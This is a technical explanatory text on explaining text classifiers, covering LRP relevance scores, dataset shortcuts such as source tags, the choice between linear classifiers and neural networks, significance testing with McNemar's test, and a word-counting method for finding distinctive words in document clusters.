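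The neural network and the older classifier were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.60 and 80.45 per cent. LRP showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag there, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection.

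Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer labelled it a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the network's decision. The same test is easy to do with text by deleting "(Reuters)" from a real article and inserting it into a fake one.

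A shortcut that affects only a fifth of a class can rank low in a class word list. If a marker has a relevance of 2 in 20 of 100 documents, its total is 40. A word with a relevance of 0.5 in all 100 documents totals 50 and ranks higher, although the marker may decide the classification wherever it occurs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the LRP scores of individual pictures by similarity. They found four ways in which the older classifier recognised horses, two of which used the tag. The grouping also revealed that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that resizing had added to the pictures, a fault they had missed when inspecting pictures one by one.

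*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) tested grouping on text with a planted shortcut, a rule based on two added tokens. Grouping documents by their word scores, calculated with gradients instead of LRP, put all the documents with the shortcut in one group that contained no others. Grouping them instead by a statistic of how words and labels occur together put 226 of the 227 documents with the shortcut in one group, but they made up only 22 per cent of it.

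Such methods find candidates, but someone still has to decide what role each one plays. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that even a watermark with a high importance score may be a suppressor rather than a shortcut, and that the scores alone cannot show which. The difference affects how the classifier performs on new data. In the posts about space, the classifier would still be perfect if d were zero everywhere, because "orbit" would then need no correction. But a classifier that relies on "(Reuters)" would fail on real articles from any other newspaper.

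Word counts and a second source can separate the cases:

| | More or less frequent in the class in this collection | Also in other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor, such as "the" | no | no |
| Shortcut, such as "(Reuters)" | yes | no |
| Characteristic word, such as "orbit" | yes | yes |

### Whether the scores are wrong

LRP arguably makes no mistake in either case, because the classifier does subtract the value of "the" and the older image classifier did rely on the tag. On Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness, an explanation that left these out would be worse. The pattern of zero for "the" would mislead a developer. Adding enough instances of "the" to the wordy post about space to raise the word's value from 2 to 3 would lower the class score from 1 to 0, and the classifier would put the post in the wrong group.

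Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) answer in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people seldom want to know only what the classifier computed. Whether they want to check a model, make a discovery or choose an intervention, they assume that a highlighted feature is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and list LRP among the methods that lack it. They also object to using deletion tests to measure correctness, because a method scores better on these tests if it highlights suppressors.

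They argue that even saying a classifier "uses" a feature is ambiguous. Making the whole post wordier raises the counts of "orbit" and "the" equally and leaves the class score unchanged, so the classifier uses "the" to make its output independent of wordiness. Similarly, when a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex, that weight may help predict job performance, or it may remove the attribute's influence from another input. A regulator would judge these two models very differently, but a faithful score for the attribute could be the same in both.

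The proposed property is too strict if it applies to each feature separately. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, neither s₁ + d nor s₂ − d is associated with the class on its own, although the class depends on the two signals they contain. Haufe and colleagues' main recommendation, which does not depend on this definition, is that researchers first state which question an explanation should answer and then test whether a method answers it.

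A class word list should contain words that distinguish the class, following Horn and colleagues' definition. The word "the" does not meet that definition, even when a perfect classifier gives it a large score. "(Reuters)" meets it for the news collection, but only because the compilers took every real article from Reuters.

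## Choosing between a linear classifier and a deeper network

A linear classifier gives exact word scores, but a network may be more accurate. Two published rules for when to prefer the network both make accuracy the deciding factor. Horn and colleagues start with a linear classifier and switch to a deep network if it "clearly outperforms" the linear one on the dataset. Molnar and colleagues also start with a simple model but add complexity in steps. One intermediate step is the generalized additive model, which replaces each input's straight line with a curve but still adds up the contributions. They accept a more complex model only if the gain in accuracy is "both significant and relevant", and they leave that judgement to the user.

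Both rules favour the linear classifier when the two models perform equally well. Horn and colleagues prefer it mainly because it saves training time, while Molnar and colleagues prefer it because people can inspect it directly. Molnar and colleagues also doubt that complex models usually predict better. They cite a study in which simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones, and another in which logistic regression predicted abnormal fetal growth as well as neural networks did.

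Neither rule sets a minimum size for the gain or covers the case where two equally accurate classifiers produce word lists of different quality. Arras and colleagues believe this happened with the newsgroup posts.

### Equal accuracy on the newsgroup posts

The linear SVM of Arras and colleagues labelled 80.10 per cent of the test posts correctly and their best network 80.19 per cent, a difference of about seven posts out of 7,532. Their other two networks did slightly worse than the SVM. Following either rule would therefore mean choosing the SVM, but Arras and colleagues preferred the network's words.

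The SVM's list for medicine had "she" in 20th place. Its list for space had "pat" in 7th, "henry" in 13th and "nicho" in 20th. The network's lists were almost entirely topic words. In the preprint, Arras and colleagues give "symptoms", "treatments" and "medication" as the network's top words for medicine.

The names the SVM relied on do help distinguish the space group in the training posts. "Henry" occurs 201 times, 79.1 per cent of them in the space group, and "nicho" occurs only in nine space posts. Like "Keith" in the atheism posts, these names help identify posts from the newsgroup but not writing about its subject in general.

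The network's design probably explains much of the difference. First names tend to have similar embeddings, so a filter that responds to "henry" is likely to respond to other first names too, which occur in every group. Repetition put "she" on the SVM's list, but it matters less in the network because each filter assigns all its relevance to one position in the text. Adding up the scores over the class, as Horn and colleagues do, would probably push "nicho" down the SVM's list.

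The network can also score words absent from its training set, such as "weightlessness", and some of these words appeared in its class lists. This is an advantage when the training set is small. But the evidence linking such a word to the class comes from the text used to train the embeddings, not from the labelled posts.

The third difference is that a network with two-word filters can use context, so it can treat "orbit" differently next to "lunar" than next to "eye". In one post about space, the SVM counted "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against medicine, which Arras and colleagues regard as an error. The network concentrated its scores for the same post on fewer and more meaningful words.

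These observations come from one post and the lists for three classes. Arras and colleagues call the judgement subjective, so they also proposed a numerical measure.

### The explanatory power index

The explanatory power index measures how well another, very simple classifier can sort documents using only their relevance scores. Arras and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. For each test post, they run LRP with the predicted class as the target.
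2. They turn the scores into one vector per post. For the network, they multiply each word's embedding by the word's relevance and add up the results, which gives 300 numbers. For the SVM, the vector simply lists the relevance of each of the 70,631 words in the vocabulary.
3. They scale all vectors to the same length and split the posts at random into two halves. Each post in one half gets the most common label among its K nearest neighbours in the other half.
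4. They repeat this for ten random splits, average the accuracy for each K and report the highest average.

In the earlier miniature network, "orbit" had an embedding of (2, 1) and a relevance of 6, and "the" had an embedding of (0.5, 0) and a relevance of −0.5. The vector for that text is 6 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0), or (11.75, 6). An element-wise version multiplies each number in the embedding by its own relevance instead of the word's total. The relevance of "orbit" was split into 4 and 2, so the vector becomes (7.75, 2).

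| Vectors made from | Weighting | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Network's LRP scores, element-wise | 0.8076 |
| Embeddings | Network's LRP scores, one per word | 0.7847 |
| Embeddings | tf-idf | 0.6816 |
| Embeddings | none | 0.6208 |
| Bag of words | SVM's LRP scores | 0.7978 |
| Bag of words | tf-idf | 0.7592 |
| Bag of words | none | 0.6669 |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network has more explanatory power than the SVM because its best result is 0.8076 and the SVM's is 0.7978. The difference is significant only at the 0.10 level, not at the usual 0.05. The network's lead also depends on the element-wise version, which uses a separate score for each component of a word's embedding. A word list needs one score per word, and with such scores the network's result is 0.7847, lower than the SVM's.

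The pretrained embeddings alone do not explain the network's result on the index. Without relevance scores, they do worse than the bag of words, whether the words are unweighted or weighted by tf-idf. The network's relevance scores raise the index by 0.13 over tf-idf weighting, compared with only 0.04 for the SVM's.

A more serious problem is that the relevance scores contain the classifier's prediction, since the first step uses the predicted class as the target. A useless explanation method could give every post predicted to be about space the same vector, every post predicted to be about medicine a different one, and so on for each class. A post's nearest neighbours would then be the posts with the same prediction, and most of them would carry that label. The index would be about 0.80, the classifier's accuracy, even though the vectors contain no information about individual words. The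 two best indices are very close to the classifiers' accuracies of 0.8019 and 0.8010. The index probably measures mainly accuracy, so it is a poor way to choose between two equally accurate classifiers.

A fairer comparison would weight the same embeddings with the SVM's relevance scores, so that both sets of vectors had 300 numbers, but Arras and colleagues do not report this combination. Their results give no strong reason to depart from the two rules in a tie, unless the reader needs scores for unseen words or wants a list that depends less on the names in one collection.

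### Where networks now have a clear lead

In 2017, Arras and colleagues cited earlier work in which convolutional networks overtook linear tf-idf classifiers only on collections with millions of documents. Their explanation was that vocabulary differs enough between topics for a linear classifier to separate them. Pretrained transformers now need far fewer labelled documents, but linear classifiers still do better on topics than on other classification tasks.

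*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets. The table shows the macro-F1, in per cent, of a linear SVM on tf-idf values and of two models fine-tuned on each dataset, the transformer RoBERTa and the large language model Llama 3.1.

| Dataset | Task | Documents | Linear SVM | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
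| 20 Newsgroups | topic | 18,846 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| WOS-5736 | topic | 5,736 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| AG News | topic | 127,600 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| MEDLINE | topic | 860,424 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Yelp reviews | sentiment | 5,000 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| SST2 | sentiment | 9,613 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC | question type | 5,952 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

RoBERTa leads the linear classifier by 14 points on SST2 and 27 on TREC, although both datasets have fewer than 10,000 documents. On MEDLINE, which has 860,424 documents, it leads by 1.4. The kind of text therefore matters more here than the number of documents. Texts average about ten words in TREC and 19 in SST2, so a linear classifier has few words to add up, and their order and combination matter more. Yelp reviews are about sentiment, like SST2, but they average 132 words, and RoBERTa leads by only three points.

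Scores from different studies of the same collection are not comparable. Cunha and colleagues report 89.8 per cent for a linear SVM on 20 Newsgroups, almost ten points above the accuracy Arras and colleagues measured. Cunha and colleagues used a different measure and mixed older and newer posts in cross-validation, while Arras and colleagues tested on posts later than those used for training.

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) removed headers and footers from the posts, which made the task harder. They compared several language models with logistic regression and Complement Naive Bayes, a linear classifier that calculates its weights directly from word counts. The figures are accuracies in per cent. The researchers tested the large language models on 500 documents per collection, so differences of two or three points involving those models could be due to chance.

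| Classifier | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.3 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Complement Naive Bayes | 71.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 67.2 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.3 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no training on the task | 71.8 | 89.0 | 97.8 |

The networks again have their largest lead on sentiment. On the newsgroup posts, the small transformer DistilBERT was no better than logistic regression and did worse than Naive Bayes at every training size. On the other two collections, it overtook Naive Bayes with about 250 labelled texts. Naive Bayes beat logistic regression by four points on the newsgroup posts, so a comparison should include more than one linear classifier before it is used to conclude that a network is better.

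Sada and colleagues suspected that the untrained language model's pretraining data included the Amazon reviews. On financial news texts, which were less likely to be in that data, the model classified 73.0 per cent correctly and Naive Bayes classified 81.7 per cent correctly.

Some tasks fall between these extremes. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) compares classifiers that sort software bug reports into four levels of severity. On 2,000 reports, the best linear classifier was right 49.1 per cent of the time, the transformer CodeBERT 51.8 per cent and a fine-tuned Llama 3 52.7 per cent. The networks were trained on slightly more reports. The labels probably explain part of the difficulty, because reporters often give the same fault different severities. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish text. Logistic regression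 reached a macro-F1 of 0.868 and the fine-tuned transformer 0.911, but on texts from another source their scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496.

The results also vary with very few labels. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, sorted public statements about a German nuclear waste repository into 14 topics, with only 189 statements for training. The most accurate classifier was a linear one that used sentence embeddings, which a pretrained transformer produces by turning each text into 768 numbers. It beat language models with over 70 billion parameters, though these had no training on the task. It also beat the same linear classifier on tf-idf values, and that advantage must come from the embeddings. But its word scores would not be exact, because LRP would have to pass the relevance back through the transformer to reach the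 words.

*Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned two language models on a few hundred of one user's emails. Before fine-tuning, both did worse than a tf-idf classifier. Fine-tuning closed 86 per cent of the gap for the smaller model and put the larger one slightly ahead of the classifier. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured how many labelled texts the transformer DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options without training on the task. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 texts for hate speech but 2,500 to 5,000 for one collection of user requests. On another collection of user requests, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

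LRP needs a model's weights and the output of every layer. A model that runs on its owner's servers, like Jev, usually returns only an answer or probabilities, so even if it scores highly, it can't be used directly to produce a word list with LRP. The choice is therefore between a linear classifier and a deeper network whose weights are available.

### A gain of six points

Suppose someone tests a linear classifier and a network on the same 1,000 documents. The two are both right or both wrong on 900 of them. Only the network is right on 80, and only the linear classifier is right on the other 20. The network's accuracy is therefore 6 percentage points higher.

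McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could be due to chance. It uses only the documents on which exactly one classifier is right. If the two were equally good, each of these 100 documents would be equally likely to favour either one, as in 100 coin tosses. The expected result would be 50 to 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 is six standard deviations too high. The test statistic is the square of that figure:

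(80 − 20)² / (80 + 20) = 36

The probability of a result at least this uneven is about two in a billion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 4.1 to 7.9 points.

The same gain is weaker evidence if the classifiers disagree more often. If only the network is right on 230 documents and only the linear classifier is right on 170, the statistic is 60² / 400, or 9, and the p-value is 0.003. In the bug reports of Kanatov and colleagues, only CodeBERT was right on 373 and only a combination of tf-idf classifiers was right on 309, so the statistic is 6.0 and the p-value is about 0.015. Correcting for the study's ten comparisons raised the p-value to 0.079, so the gain of 3.2 points was no longer significant. On the newsgroup posts, a difference of seven would be significant only if there were no more than about a dozen posts that exactly one classifier got right, which is hardly possible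 for two such different classifiers.

McNemar's test compares two particular trained classifiers, so its result may not hold if they are retrained. Kanatov and colleagues trained each model once and warn that their intervals leave out the variation between seeds. The accuracy of the CamemBERT classifiers described earlier varied by 3.5 points with the seed alone. A six-point gain would probably remain after retraining, but it is worth training the network several times to make sure.

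In this example, the network clearly outperforms the linear classifier, so Horn and colleagues would take the words from the network. Molnar and colleagues would consider the gain significant but would still need to decide whether it is relevant. That depends partly on which classes improve. Suppose there are ten classes of 100 documents, and accuracy rises from 86 to 92 per cent. If each class gains six documents, the linear classifier already classifies most of every class correctly, and its word lists are probably usable. If all 60 belong to one class, the linear classifier may get only 30 of that class's 100 documents right, while the network gets 90. The linear classifier's list for that class is then suspect, but its lists for the other nine are still usable.

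It also matters why the network is better. If it has learned that "not good" is negative, a list of single words can't show this, because it adds up the relevance of "good" over all reviews. Adding two-word phrases to the linear classifier's vocabulary may close part of the gap and would list "not good" separately. This follows Molnar and colleagues' advice to add complexity in steps.

The phrase selection method of Horn and colleagues would not be enough for sentiment classification, because it finds fixed expressions like names. It divides the number of times a phrase occurs by the count of its more frequent word and keeps the phrase if the result is above a threshold such as 0.1. If "not" occurs 10,000 times and "not good" 200 times, the result is 0.02, so the method leaves out "not good". Including all frequent pairs would be better for sentiment.

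If the network is still much more accurate after that, the gain has to outweigh propagation rules that may distribute relevance wrongly and scores that change with the seed. Averaging over about ten retrained networks reduces the variation between seeds but doesn't correct the propagation rules, and it multiplies the computing time. On 20 Newsgroups, Cunha and colleagues needed under three minutes to train and test a linear SVM once, 22 minutes for RoBERTa and 2.3 hours for Llama 3.1. Ten runs would take about 3.6 hours with RoBERTa and 23 hours with Llama. For a single word list, RoBERTa's computing time is no longer a strong objection. It may be for someone who has to classify and explain millions of documents, since CodeBERT took 49 milliseconds per bug report on a laptop and the tf-idf classifiers took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

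For the six-point gain, a sensible choice is to keep the linear lists for classes the linear classifier recognises well and use averaged network scores for the others. This applies only to describing the texts, not to explaining a particular classifier's decisions.

### Counting words without a classifier

Horn and colleagues' third method avoids the choice between classifiers by comparing how many documents contain a word. It calculates two rates for each word and class. The class rate is the share of the class's documents that contain the word. The outside rate is the average of the shares in the other classes plus their standard deviation. For example, if the two other classes have shares of 0.01 and 0.05, the average is 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the outside rate is 0.05. Adding the standard deviation penalises words that are common in some of the other classes. Horn and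 colleagues avoided using the highest share instead because a class with very few documents could then have too much influence.

The distinctive-word score is the mean of two parts:

- the difference, which is the class rate minus the outside rate, or zero if that is negative
- the quotient, which is the class rate divided by the outside rate, limited to the range from 1 to 4, minus 1 and divided by 3

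For a word with a class rate of 0.30 and an outside rate of 0.05, the difference is 0.25. The ratio is 6, which the limit reduces to 4, so the quotient is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. The score is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625.

| Class rate | Outside rate | Difference | Quotient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.975 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.083 |

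The difference alone would rank a word with rates of 0.60 and 0.50 above one with rates of 0.08 and 0.01, although the second word is eight times as common in the class as elsewhere. The quotient corrects this, but alone it would give the first two words in the table the same score.

Horn and colleagues chose this combination to find new topics in the news. Most articles on a given day do not mention a new event, but many more do than the day before. The researchers applied the method to *New York Times* snippets from the week of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. A clustering program had grouped the articles by similarity into more than 50 clusters of at least three articles each, including one about an avalanche in Italy and another about Betsy DeVos's nomination as education secretary.

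A cluster of three articles provides hardly any training data for a classifier and no useful way to test it. With two articles for training and one for testing, accuracy on that cluster can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Horn and colleagues preferred counting for exploration because it needs no test set, takes very little time and produces a list for every cluster.

Small clusters can also inflate a word's score. In a cluster of three articles, a word that occurs in one of them and nowhere else has a class rate of 0.33. Its quotient is 1 and its score is 0.67, higher than the score of a word found in 30 per cent of a large class. Requiring a word to occur in at least two or three articles of the cluster can prevent this. Horn and colleagues also warn that a comparison of two periods can pick up words like "Tuesday" if one period has more Tuesdays than the other.
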